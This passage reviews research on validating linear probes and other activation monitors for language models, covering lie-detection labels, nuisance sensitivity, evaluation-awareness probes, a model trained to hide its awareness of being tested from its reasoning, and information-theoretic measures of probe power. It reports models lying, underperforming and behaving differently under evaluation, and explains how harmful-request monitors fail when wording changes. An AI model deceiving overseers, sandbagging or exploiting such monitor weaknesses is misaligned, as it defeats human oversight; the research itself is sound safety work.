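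Rejecting a label is legitimate when the evidence against it does not come from the probe. Cooney and colleagues, for example, examined a dataset in which a wrong answer counts as a lie if the model had answered correctly without pressure. A separate language model, which was given no probe scores, checked the answers marked as correct. Its verdict differed from the marking in 34 per cent of the cases labelled as lies and in 13 per cent of those labelled honest. Because the check covered both groups, it could have raised or lowered any detector's measured performance.

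The evidence about the maths model is mixed. The activation oracle also did worst on this model, catching only 6 per cent of its lies. But it read activations from the same transcripts as the probe, so both could have failed for the same reason. The oracle read all 64 layers at every token, whereas the probe read only six layers of the final question and reply. The oracle's AUROC was 0.80, against 0.63 for the probe, which suggests that the activations contained relevant information that the probe missed.

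Hollinsworth and colleagues then added a previous turn in which the model underperformed on a maths question, and the probe's AUROC rose to 0.93. The same change raised the AUROC for all eight models. This shows that the probe works when the transcript contains an example of the behaviour, but not that the original label was wrong.

There is also evidence for the label, because the team kept only lies for which the chain of thought had revealed the goal. They usually ran the probe on transcripts without that reasoning, so the model might have believed one thing when it wrote the denial and another when it processed the shortened transcript. But even with the reasoning left in, the probe's AUROC on this model was only 0.70. Both the label and the probe are probably at fault.

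If researchers explained every miss by saying that the model did not believe otherwise, no result could count against the probe. To prevent this, they can set the rule for excluding labels before they see the scores, apply it to the probe's successes as well as its failures, and test any new explanation on new cases. The two models with a secret assumption about gender show that a probe can fail such a test. The oracle and self-report both agreed closely with the labels for these models, so the probe's lower scores must count as errors by the probe.

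An operator may not be able to use the excuse. If the alarm is meant to catch models that underperform, failing to flag one is a miss whatever the model believes. The same is true of a model that does harm without lying. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) reports that its probes detected a model it calls the Liar 96 to 100 per cent of the time, but missed one it calls the Fanatic.

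### Correct labels that fit two targets

Even correct labels may not determine what a probe has learnt to detect. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a game in which a model knows a secret bit and is supposed to tell it to an ally but give a rival the opposite value. With an ally, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on conversations with allies gets the same labels whether the researcher calls it a truth probe or a prescribed-answer probe.

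With a rival, the prescribed answer is 1 whenever the true bit is 0, and the reverse. Let A be the probe's AUROC for the true bit in these conversations. If the labels switch from the truth to the prescribed answer, the two groups change places, so

AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − A

Jayabahu trained the open model Gemma-2-9B by reward until it lied to rivals every time. Last-layer probes trained on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth in conversations with rivals. The same probes had an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer, and probes trained on both allies and rivals recovered the true bit perfectly from the same activations, so the low score does not show that the model had learnt to hide the truth from the probe.

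The second set of probes had about twice as many training examples, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels. The prompt also stated the bit, so the probe may have detected a copy of the input rather than a belief. In a version where the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers, probes trained on both groups could still recover it in the later layers, but none of the models Jayabahu tested in that version lied reliably.

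Testing on additional honest conversations would not have revealed the ambiguity. In another experiment, two probes for the same Llama model both scored perfectly on held-out conversations with allies. On the same conversations with rivals, one had an AUROC of 0.080 for the truth and the other 0.986. Jayabahu recommends training on both honest and deceptive contexts, much as the FIBS dataset combines true and false first answers with both replies. This requires labelled examples of deception, which an operator may not have for a model that nobody has yet caught deceiving.

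## Whether the score follows the concept or something correlated with it

In Jayabahu's game, the truth and the prescribed answer are opposites whenever the model talks to a rival, so a researcher can easily tell which one a probe has learnt. Most targets are only correlated with something else, and a probe can respond to both. A probe for harmful requests may respond partly to harm and partly to alarming words, and its AUROC does not show how much each contributes. Finding this out requires discriminant evidence, and the most direct way to get it is to change the nuisance variable while holding the target fixed and see whether the score changes.

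### Two scores with the same AUROC

In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) uses two invented scores to explain the problem. Let T be 1 if a text has the target property and 0 if it does not, and define N the same way for the nuisance. The two scores are s₁ = T and s₂ = T + 0.5N.

| Target T | Nuisance N | s₁ | s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
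| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

Both scores rank every text with the target above every text without it, so both have an AUROC of 1. But adding the nuisance to a text raises s₂ by 0.5 and leaves s₁ unchanged.

A much stronger dependence on the nuisance can also go unnoticed if the nuisance usually accompanies the target. The score s₃ = T + 1.5N depends more on the nuisance than on the target, but it ranks a pair wrongly only if the text with the target lacks the nuisance and the other text has it. If 90 per cent of texts with the target have the nuisance and 90 per cent of texts without the target lack it, this happens in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent of pairs, so the AUROC is 0.99. On the same texts, even a score equal to N alone has an AUROC of 0.90.

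Klein measures the dependence as follows:

nuisance sensitivity = (average change in the score when an edit changes only the nuisance) / (average gap in score between texts with and without the target)

The gap is measured on data in which the target and nuisance are independent. The sign is positive if the score moves in the direction expected from the training correlation. A sensitivity of 1 means that changing the nuisance moves the score as far as changing the target would. The sensitivity is 0 for s₁, 0.5 for s₂ and 1.5 for s₃.

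### How much equally accurate probes differ

Klein measured this sensitivity in four settings. The last column gives the number of edited texts that passed a check, out of those available.

| Texts | Target | Nuisance | Edit | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | People rewrote the remarks about food | 86 of 210 |
| Biographies | Surgeon or nurse | Gender | A language model swapped pronouns, gendered nouns and first names | 1,451 of 1,561 |
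| Product reviews | Negative opinion | Negation | "doesn't work" became "fails" | 834 of 1,427 |
| Product reviews | Negative opinion | First person | "Would recommend" became "I would recommend" | 736 of 1,083 |

Klein checked the edits by having two language models compare the original and edited texts, without labels showing which was which. Klein kept a pair only if both models judged that the target had stayed the same and that the edit had caused no other major change. Both also had to detect a change in the nuisance, except in the product reviews, where Klein used a word list instead. Klein also made placebo edits, which replace neutral words with synonyms, to measure how much a score moves when a text changes in an irrelevant way.

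In each setting, Klein fitted 70 ordinary linear probes to each of two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, using ten fitting methods at each of seven layers. The table shows results for training data in which the nuisance accompanied the target 90 per cent of the time. It includes only probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's, within a margin of 0.01.

| Target and nuisance | Best AUROC, Qwen / Gemma | Sensitivity, Qwen | Sensitivity, Gemma |
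|---|---|---|---|
| Service and food | 0.966 / 0.979 | 0.54 to 0.83 | 0.25 to 0.63 |
| Occupation and gender | 0.998 / 0.998 | 0.09 to 0.42 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
| Opinion and negation | 0.992 / 0.994 | 0.03 to 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Opinion and first person | 0.993 / 0.994 | 0.11 to 0.22 | 0.06 to 0.25 |

Median changes after placebo edits were only 0.01 to 0.06, but the scores of some "service" probes moved most of the way to the opposite verdict when only the remarks about food changed. This resembles the halo effect that Mayo studied in people's ratings of one another.

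Convergent evidence alone would not have revealed the problem with these probes. When an edit changed only the remarks about service, the score of every highly accurate probe moved by 0.84 to 1.19 times the gap, as a service score should. A developer also cannot avoid the problem by choosing the most accurate probe. For Gemma, higher AUROC went with lower nuisance sensitivity on restaurant reviews (rank correlation −0.61) but with higher sensitivity on biographies (0.38).

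### Why probes take up a nuisance

In the two settings with product reviews, a correlation in the probe's own training data was enough to make its score depend on a nuisance feature. Klein selected training reviews so that the first person and negation accompanied negative opinions at the same rate. Median sensitivity was 0.12 to 0.17 for the first person and 0.05 to 0.06 for negation. If probes only inherited associations from ordinary language, they would respond more to negation, which is more common in ordinary reviews when the opinion is negative (64 per cent of reviews against 30), while the first person is about equally common in both (66 and 68 per cent).

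Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that training can have this effect on linear probes even when the nuisance doesn't improve accuracy. To see why, suppose that activations have two entries, the first for the target and the second for the nuisance. The entries have the same sign in the two cases that are hardest to separate, a positive at (1, 1) and a negative at (−1, −1). They have opposite signs in two easier cases, a positive at (3, −1) and a negative at (−3, 1).

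The first entry alone is enough to classify all four cases correctly. But standard training, if it runs long enough on data like these, approaches the boundary whose nearest case is as far away as possible. A boundary that uses only the first entry is 1 unit from the nearest case, while one that weights both entries equally is √2, or about 1.41, units from all four. Training therefore favours a probe that depends on the nuisance as much as on the target.

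Breaking the correlation in the training data removed most of the effect. When the nuisance was equally common with and without the target, the average sensitivity of Klein's most accurate probes stayed within 0.08 of zero for occupation and for both product-review settings. On restaurant reviews, it fell to between 0.02 and 0.28 for Qwen. The median probe's scores on individual reviews still changed by about 0.25, but many of these changes cancelled out in the average. The remaining sensitivity may partly arise because the model's own directions for food and service are similar, so a probe trained to detect one can also respond to the other, even when the training data is balanced.

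Developers who cannot balance their data can still select the probe with the highest AUROC on conflicting cases, which are positives without the nuisance and negatives with it. On such cases, s₂ has an AUROC of 1 and s₃ has 0. When Klein tried this rule on Qwen, it lowered sensitivity from 0.69 to 0.54 on restaurant reviews, from 0.22 to 0.13 on biographies and from 0.17 to 0.11 for the first person. It lowered average AUROC by at most 0.012.

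Klein also fitted probes to activations after removing the average difference that the nuisance makes among cases with the same target value. When these probes were among the candidates, the rule always chose one of them, and the three figures fell to 0.34, 0.03 and 0.07. Both remedies need labels for the nuisance but no edited texts. The AUROC on conflicting cases is only a stress test, however, because a score equal to −N would also be perfect on them.

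The study is limited to linear probes on two fairly small models, and a probe that passes the test for one named nuisance may still depend on another that nobody thought of. Two further language models reread a sample of the accepted edits and rated 12 to 22 per cent of those involving negation as wrong, often because the strength of the opinion had changed. The ranking of the probes was much the same whether Klein used all the edits or only the accepted ones, so bad edits are unlikely to explain the differences between probes, though they make the exact size of each sensitivity less certain.

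### Probes for evaluation awareness

Klein could define every target and check for it in the text. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is much harder to separate from features that correlate with it. Developers want to detect it because a model that behaves better during tests would make the results look too good. The usual probe learns to distinguish benchmark questions from real users' chatbot messages, but these differ in layout, vocabulary and subject as well as purpose.

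*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* separates purpose from format with four sets of prompts. The figures show the share of prompts that a probe on Llama-3.1-8B classified as evaluation. The usual training used only the first and last rows, while balanced training used all four.

| Prompts | Purpose | Format | Usual training | Balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
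| User messages rewritten as benchmark questions | Deployment | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | Evaluation | Casual | 0% | 100% |
| User messages | Deployment | Casual | 0% | 0% |

After the usual training, the probe's score tracked format almost perfectly, regardless of purpose. Rewriting user messages in an academic tone without the benchmark layout barely changed the score, so the probe was responding to the layout rather than to formality.

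The success of balanced training is less convincing. Opening lines with no question attached contain little from which a model could infer that it is in a test, yet the probe classified all of them as evaluation. Both sets of deployment prompts also began as messages from one collection, while the evaluation prompts came from others. The study used the same collections for training and testing, so the probe may have learnt to recognise where a prompt came from.

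Many studies instead build the probe from the difference between average activations on prompts that announce a test and on prompts that announce ordinary use. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) tested how much the result depends on the wording of the announcement. Noël paired each of six test announcements with each of six ordinary-use announcements and kept the tasks identical, which gave 36 probe directions per model.

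Two directions have a cosine of 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Directions built from the same pair of announcements but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions built from different announcements had a cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. If each direction captured the model's sense that it is being tested, the wording of the announcements should have mattered far less.

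The wording of the announcements also determined whether evaluation awareness appeared to rise or fall as models get larger, a question on which two earlier studies had reached opposite conclusions. Noël scored four sizes of Qwen2.5 by how far the probe's AUROC was from 0.5 at its best layer. The correlation between this score and model size was positive for 21 of the 36 pairs of announcements and negative for 15. It ranged from −0.99 to 0.94, and both published results lie within that range.

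Four models are very few for a correlation, but the sign of the correlation also changed with the wording in two other model families. In the main analysis, differences between models accounted for only 0.8 per cent of the variation in the scores. Adding test questions would barely improve the reliability of comparisons between models. Averaging over about nine pairs of announcements would make those comparisons acceptably reliable if models differ as much as the published figures suggest.

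Noël also found a problem with the test set, 400 prompts that researchers in this area often use. A classifier that only counted words separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.993, because one class is multiple-choice questions and the other is real requests. A probe can therefore score well on this test set without detecting anything about evaluation. Noël concludes only that this method cannot establish that models have a representation of being tested, not that they lack one.

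*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) provides the most favourable evidence about such probes. When Nayan and colleagues rewrote prompts from the same collection, the accuracy of Gemma-2-9B's own answers about whether it was being tested fell from 57.5 to 33.8 per cent, but a probe trained on the original prompts kept an AUROC of at least 0.98. They take this as evidence of an internal signal that does not depend on format. The result does show that the probe withstands rewording, but if the rewritten prompts kept the contrast between multiple-choice questions and ordinary requests, the probe could have used that contrast.

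The convergent evidence is weak. In a comparison of six measures related to evaluation awareness across up to 37 open models, only one of the 15 correlations was significant. Models that were better at recognising test transcripts changed their behaviour less when someone reframed a harmful request (−0.79). The probe's AUROC had a correlation of only −0.11 with how well a model recognised test transcripts. Correlations across three dozen models can miss a modest relationship, but measures of a single attribute ought to agree better than this.

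### A model that marks its own awareness

None of these studies has a label for each prompt showing whether the model registered a test. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained a model to supply such a label. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents about a fictional family of models that put a section sign (§) in their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained the model to stop mentioning evaluation or the sign in its reasoning.

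When the system prompt identified the model as a member of this family, the model wrote the sign in 99.7 per cent of answers to MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, and in 14.8 per cent of answers to real users' messages. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the rate was 5 per cent, but it rose to 94 per cent when the system prompt announced an evaluation. Telling the model it was not under evaluation cut the rate to below 1 per cent on every dataset tested.

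Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the sign from the model's activations before it wrote the sign. They built their methods on the original model, which had never learnt what the sign meant. They tested linear probes, activation oracles and the Jacobian Lens, which translates activations into the words they make more likely. The table gives AUROCs for the best version of each method at the most informative position, just before the model begins to reason.

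| Prompts | Linear probe | Jacobian Lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users' messages | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Reasoning puzzles | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench, a benchmark for evaluation awareness | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Triggers, another test of evaluation awareness | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

These figures are slightly inflated because the team tried ten probes and many versions of the other methods and reported the best. A probe built from announcements of the kind Noël studied did worse, with an AUROC of 0.93 on the reasoning puzzles but between 0.44 and 0.49 on the other three sets. In the puzzles, the first word of the prompt is an obvious nuisance variable. It is always either "Answer" or "Make", and it alone predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.97.

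The label may be flawed as well as the probes. In the later stage of training, Donnelly and colleagues kept benchmark answers that had the sign and answers to users that lacked it, so the model could have learnt partly to mark the benchmark format. It also responded to explicit statements about evaluation, so format is not the whole explanation. The sign tended to appear on prompts that the original model said looked like test questions (a rank correlation of 0.42), but not on prompts where it suspected that a user was testing its limits (−0.09). A probe that accurately detected this suspicion would therefore do badly against the label.

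### The situation and the coming action

The section sign comes later in the text than the activations the probes read, so predicting it requires more than recognising a test. Many safety probes face the same difficulty, since they may detect a situation in which a model often does something rather than whether the model is about to do it.

Suppose an agent spends half its time in tempting situations, where it breaks a rule 30 per cent of the time, and half in ordinary ones, where it does so 1 per cent of the time. A probe that detects only temptation gives the same score to every tempting case. It still predicts rule-breaking with an AUROC of 0.78, because 97 per cent of the violations happen in tempting situations. Within either kind of situation, its AUROC is 0.5. To find out whether a probe tracks the action itself, a researcher has to compare cases in which the situation is the same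 but the agent acts differently.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built a direction in each of six open models from 16 pairs of prompts, such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator:" and "You are talking to a real user:". At the best layer, the direction distinguished prompts in the honesty benchmark MASK from real users' messages with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model.

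They then took 1,000 MASK prompts, had each model answer every prompt three times, and asked GPT-5.4 to rate from 0 to 3 how clearly each answer showed awareness of being tested. Every prompt came from an evaluation, so only the models' responses differed. The rank correlation between the probe's score and the rating stayed below 0.19 at every layer of every model.

That limit is weaker evidence against the probe than it seems, because at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers were rated 0, which restricts how high the correlation can be. Even a probe that ranked every aware answer above all the others could reach only about 0.41 for the model with the most aware answers and about 0.07 for the model with the fewest. The comparison with chance is better evidence. In four of the six models, the probe's highest correlation was lower than the highest for random directions.

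Adding the direction to the activations made the models say more often that they were being tested. This is evidence that the direction can influence what a model says, but it doesn't show that the score predicts what a model will say without the intervention.

### When a monitor can tolerate a nuisance

An operator can use a probe that depends on a nuisance if the nuisance goes on accompanying the target in the traffic being monitored. The invented score s₃ = T + 1.5N shows how much rests on this condition. If ρ is the share of texts with the target that have the nuisance, and also the share of texts without the target that lack it, then

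AUROC = 1 − (1 − ρ)²

| ρ in the traffic | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of s₃ | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.19 |

Suppose a hospital's software puts every question about drug doses into the same template. A monitor for such questions can rely on the template until the software changes, and the hospital will know when that happens. A monitor for harmful requests can't safely rely on wording, because the people who write the requests can change it and have a reason to.

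In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested probes that had each learnt to separate one set of harmful requests from one set of harmless ones. Each probe classified more than 98 per cent of held-out cases correctly, but on two other sets of harmful requests, the probes detected between 0 and 43 per cent.

Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of requests with harmless content while keeping the phrasing, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63 to 92 per cent of the harmless versions. When GPT-4o rephrased these versions, the probes flagged at most 17 per cent. They also flagged 40 to 80 per cent of harmless questions with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

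Training a probe on a single pair of datasets makes it more likely to depend heavily on wording. This dependence is not inevitable, since the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for Gemini flagged only 6.7 per cent of harmless cybersecurity questions.

Relying on a stable correlation may still be unacceptable if the nuisance identifies a group of people. Klein also trained probes to detect toxic comments on data in which toxicity usually went together with mentions of Muslims or LGBTQ people. The most accurate probes tended to score harmless comments about these groups as more toxic than toxic comments that mentioned neither. Klein had made the correlation artificially strong, but an operator with similar data would get a monitor with a good AUROC whose false alarms fell mainly on people discussing their own religion or sexuality.

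A claim about what the activations represent cannot rely on the correlation at all. "The activations encode evaluation" and "the activations encode multiple-choice layout" make the same predictions wherever tests have that layout. Distinguishing them requires cases where evaluation or the layout occurs without the other, even though such cases may be rare in deployment.

Nuisance sensitivity is also compatible with the representation claim, because the score s₂ contains the target in full and a better probe could extract the target without the nuisance. The sensitivity only rules out treating s₂ as a measure of the target alone.

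### How to test rival explanations

The evidence from these studies suggests a procedure for any probe presented as a measure of a concept. The examples refer to McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes probe.

1. **Name the rival attributes before looking at the scores.** For the high-stakes probe they would include urgent wording, medical vocabulary, length and layout. A classifier that only counts words can suggest others, since its most heavily weighted words show how the two classes differ on the surface. Researchers can also train probes for the rivals. *Probing the Probes* (2025) compares ordinary concept probes with deliberately misaligned ones, trained to detect features that merely accompany the concept, and finds that accurate probes often rely heavily on such features.

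2. **Edit each rival alone, and then the target alone.** McKenzie and colleagues made one such edit when they removed the word "emergency". The edits should be to the text. Changing the activations is not an equivalent test, because Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, found that altering a single internal feature often affects several concepts, even though most features respond to only one.

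3. **Compare the changes with placebo edits of about the same size.** Klein's synonym swaps were smaller than the rewritten remarks about food, which makes them a weak comparison for that setting. If the edits come from a language model, people should check a sample, and the researcher should report individual changes as well as the average, in which opposite changes can cancel out.

4. **Look for agreement with a different method.** A second linear probe trained on the same prompts is too similar to count for much, and so is the same probe with one choice of announcement instead of another. A researcher could instead ask Llama which of two conversations has more at stake and compare its ranking with the probe's. Both could still be following the word "emergency", so the comparison should include the edited texts, where the word and the stakes no longer go together.

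## How the power of a probe changes what its success shows

A probe can pass tests with edited texts and still be poor evidence about what the model represents, because the probe may compute the property itself. Suppose someone trains a second large model on Llama's activations, and it learns to judge the stakes of a conversation so well that words such as "emergency" don't mislead it. If the activations contain enough information to reconstruct the conversation, the second model could be working out the stakes from the conversation, even if Llama doesn't represent them at all.

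An operator who wants an alarm may not care how much of a probe's success comes from the probed model and how much from the probe itself, but a researcher who claims that the model represents a property has to separate the two contributions.

### The information ceiling

Information theory measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. The entropy H(Y) is the average number of bits someone needs to learn the label Y. It is 1 bit if high and low stakes are equally common. H(Y | X) is the average number that someone still needs after seeing the text X, and the difference is the mutual information:

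I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

A model with fixed weights computes its activations A from the text, so A = f(X). They cannot contain more information about the label than the text does, as Gao noted in comparing probes with text monitors. The general rule is the data-processing inequality:

I(Y; A) ≤ I(Y; X)

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that a model's activations contain as much information about a label as the sentence itself does, because two different sentences almost never produce exactly the same activations. An unlimited probe with unlimited training data could therefore decode any property that the text determines. It could do so even from an untrained network, if that network gave different sentences different activations. The probe's success would show that the text determines the property, which people usually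 know already.

The inequality applies to the whole input, but a single token's activation can contain more information than the word itself, because the model's layers mix in information from earlier words. We can therefore reasonably ask how much information the activation adds to the word.

There is an important exception for labels that depend on the model's own weights. If θ stands for the weights and researchers compare several models, then A = f(X, θ), and the ceiling becomes

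I(Y; A) ≤ I(Y; X, θ)

A model's activations can contain more information about the label Y than I(Y; X), the amount contained in the input. If 20 copies of a model are each trained to keep a different secret word and then given the same prompt, the prompt contains no information about which word a copy is hiding, but the copy's activations could contain up to log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits, enough to identify the word. Similarly, two models in the FIBS study issued the same denial, one truthfully and one not. Labels of this kind provide the cleanest tests of an expressive probe, because the probe cannot succeed by inferring them from the input.

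### Control tasks

Most labels do not depend on the weights in this way, so researchers need another way to estimate how much of the work a probe does. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, suggest giving the probe a second task that the model cannot have learnt. They probed ELMo, an older language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb, using 45 tags. For the control task they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same in every sentence. "Dog" might always count as a verb, for instance, and "run" as a number. A probe can only learn these tags by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang then define

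selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The multilayer probes in the table have one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units between the activation and the answer, except the last, which has a single hidden layer of 10 units.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
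| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Replacing the linear probe with one that has a hidden layer of 1,000 units raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones, so most of the added power was used for memorising. Dropout, a common method of preventing overfitting, did not reliably make the multilayer probes more selective, but shrinking the hidden layer did.

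Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may be more accurate on the first layer only because word identity is easier to read from it.

Pimentel and colleagues object that a lookup table solves the control task, so choosing the most selective probe means choosing one that is bad at memorising. They see no reason to penalise memorising, because memorising words is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) used a language model as a probe by prompting it. The model scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, only about 20 points less than on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the study, but another of the study's tests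 pointed to the opposite conclusion. Low selectivity therefore shows only that a probe could have memorised the task.

High selectivity is also easy to overrate, because control tasks test for memorising and don't control for nuisance variables. A linear probe that detects urgent wording can be just as selective as one that detects stakes. Yet *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity as an indication that the representation genuinely encodes the target.

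Belinkov notes that it is unclear how to apply control tasks to properties of whole sentences, and the same problem arises with conversations. If every conversation had its own random label, the training labels would not help predict the test labels, and every probe would have a test AUROC of about 0.5. The random labels must therefore be tied to something that recurs across conversations. For the high-stakes probe, this could be the topic, so that all conversations about insulin were labelled "low" and all those about restaurants "high". A probe that learnt such labels easily could also have achieved its score on the real task by memorising which topics tend to be high-stakes.

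*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) is a recent example of this approach. Its probes predict whether an activation from a model's chain of thought will succeed in a patching experiment, in which researchers insert an activation from one run into another. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. The study therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. These controls could learn only the success rate at each position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 AUROC on a Llama model and 0.26 on a Qwen model.

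### Description length

A control task needs a second set of labels, and its result depends on the size of the probe and the amount of training data. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, instead measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. Suppose two people have the activations, but only one has the labels. The measure is the number of bits that person must send for the other to recover every label.

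In the online version, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. Nobody has a probe for the first block, so each of its labels costs log₂ K bits, where K is the number of possible labels. Both people then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block. A correct label to which the probe assigns the probability p costs only −log₂ p bits. If t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, the total is

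L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(yᵢ)

where the sum covers all the later labels, and p(yᵢ) comes from the probe trained on the blocks before label i.

For example, 16 yes/no labels can be encoded in blocks of four, four and eight. The first block takes 4 bits. If a probe trained on those four labels assigns a probability of 0.8 to each correct answer, the second block takes 1.3 bits. If the next probe reaches 0.95, the last block takes 0.6 bits, for a total of 5.9. If the regularity is harder to find, so that the probe is still guessing after four labels and reaches 0.95 only after eight, the second block takes 4 bits and the total is 8.6. Both probes end up equally good, but the second description is longer because that probe needed more data.

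Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a probe that has two hidden layers. Layer 0 consists of ELMo's word embeddings, which do not yet include any context.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / random tags | Description length, real / random tags (thousands of bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% / 96.3% | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 115 / 717 |

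At layer 0 the probe predicted random tags more accurately than real ones, but the random tags took almost twice as many bits to describe. A second version of this description-length measure counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights and removes units that don't save more bits than they add. On layer 1, this left hidden layers of 55 and 35 units for the real tags and 272 and 260 for the random ones. Across ten probe designs, accuracy on layer 0 ranked the real and random tags wrongly eight times, and description length never did.

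The measure separates trained networks from untrained ones less sharply. Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a copy that kept the word embeddings but had random weights in the layers above. Their probes for this test used attention, so they learnt how much weight to give each token in a phrase. In the first two tasks in the table, the probe labels words and phrases by grammatical type, and in the third it identifies who did what to whom. Each cell gives accuracy, then description length in thousands of bits, this time by the version that counts weights.

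| Task | Word embeddings only | Random layer 1 | Trained layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 91.3% / 483 | 95.7% / 273 | 97.8% / 209 |
| Phrase types | 75.9% / 1,181 | 77.6% / 877 | 86.4% / 603 |
| Who did what to whom | 81.1% / 411 | 84.4% / 306 | 91.9% / 228 |

The trained network gave the shortest description in every row. But the random network, which had learnt nothing about combining words, achieved between 53 and 77 per cent of the trained network's reduction in description length compared with the embeddings. A probe with attention can use context that random layers have mixed together, so a researcher needs to run it on an untrained copy of the network before crediting training with the result.

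A short description means that a property is easy for one family of probes to learn from one dataset, which can also be true of a nuisance variable. There is some evidence that easy extraction is related to use. Belinkov cites work by Lovering and colleagues in which models tended to make predictions consistent with properties that had short descriptions, though this is only a correlation.

### Information that a given family of probes can use

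Alain and Bengio's photograph of a lion and its raw file contain the same information, but the photograph is far easier to use. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, quantify this difference by measuring information relative to an observer with limited abilities. In their example, an intercepted coded message contains, in Shannon's sense, everything about the sender's plans, but it is useless to a reader who can't break the code.

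Let V be a family of probes, such as all linear ones. The usable entropy is the lowest average loss that any member of the family can achieve:

H_V(Y | A) = the minimum over probes q in V of the average of −log₂ q(Y | A)

The usable information is the improvement over predicting without the activations:

I_V(A → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | A)

(Strictly, the family may only approach the minimum.) If V contains every possible function, this quantity is ordinary mutual information. For smaller families, computation can increase it.

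For example, suppose the activation has two entries, each 0 or 1 with equal probability and independent of the other, and the label is 1 if exactly one entry is 1. Together the entries determine the label, so the mutual information between the activation and the label is 1 bit. But no straight line separates (0, 1) and (1, 0) from (0, 0) and (1, 1), and a linear probe can do no better than assign a probability of one half every time. The usable information for linear probes is therefore 0. If the network's next layer adds a third entry that equals the label, the usable information rises to 1 bit. The layer has made existing information easier to use, but it has created no information in Shannon's sense, as *Data Checklist* (2024) explains of such features.

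With this definition, researchers can replace the vague question of whether activations encode stakes with the question of how much information about stakes a linear probe, or another named family of probes, can use at a given layer. For a stricter comparison, they can measure conditional usable information, which is what the activations add for a probe that already has some other attribute, such as the conversation's topic or length. But the choice of V needs a justification. Researchers often choose linear probes because the model's later layers can easily read a direction, though those layers also compute nonlinear functions and could use information that a linear probe misses.

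### The case for the most powerful probe

Pimentel and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same theory. If the purpose of probing is to estimate how much information activations contain, researchers should use the best probe they can train. A probe q with an average loss of L(q) bits proves that

I(Y; A) ≥ H(Y) − L(q)

A lower loss gives a tighter lower bound on the information that activations contain about the labels, whatever the size of the probe. On this view there is no difference between a probe learning the task and a representation containing the answer, because a probe can't predict held-out labels from activations that contain no information about them.

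Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the distinction by splitting the loss into parts:

L(q) = H(Y) − I(Y; A) + D(q)

Here D(q) is the probe's own error, the gap between its predictions and the best possible ones, and is never negative. A low loss requires both an informative representation and a probe that has learnt to read it. The lower bound still holds, but D(q) affects how to interpret a difference between layers. If a linear probe's loss falls from one layer to the next, and the deeper layer can't contain more information about the text, then the fall must come from a smaller D(q), which means the property has become easier for that probe to read.

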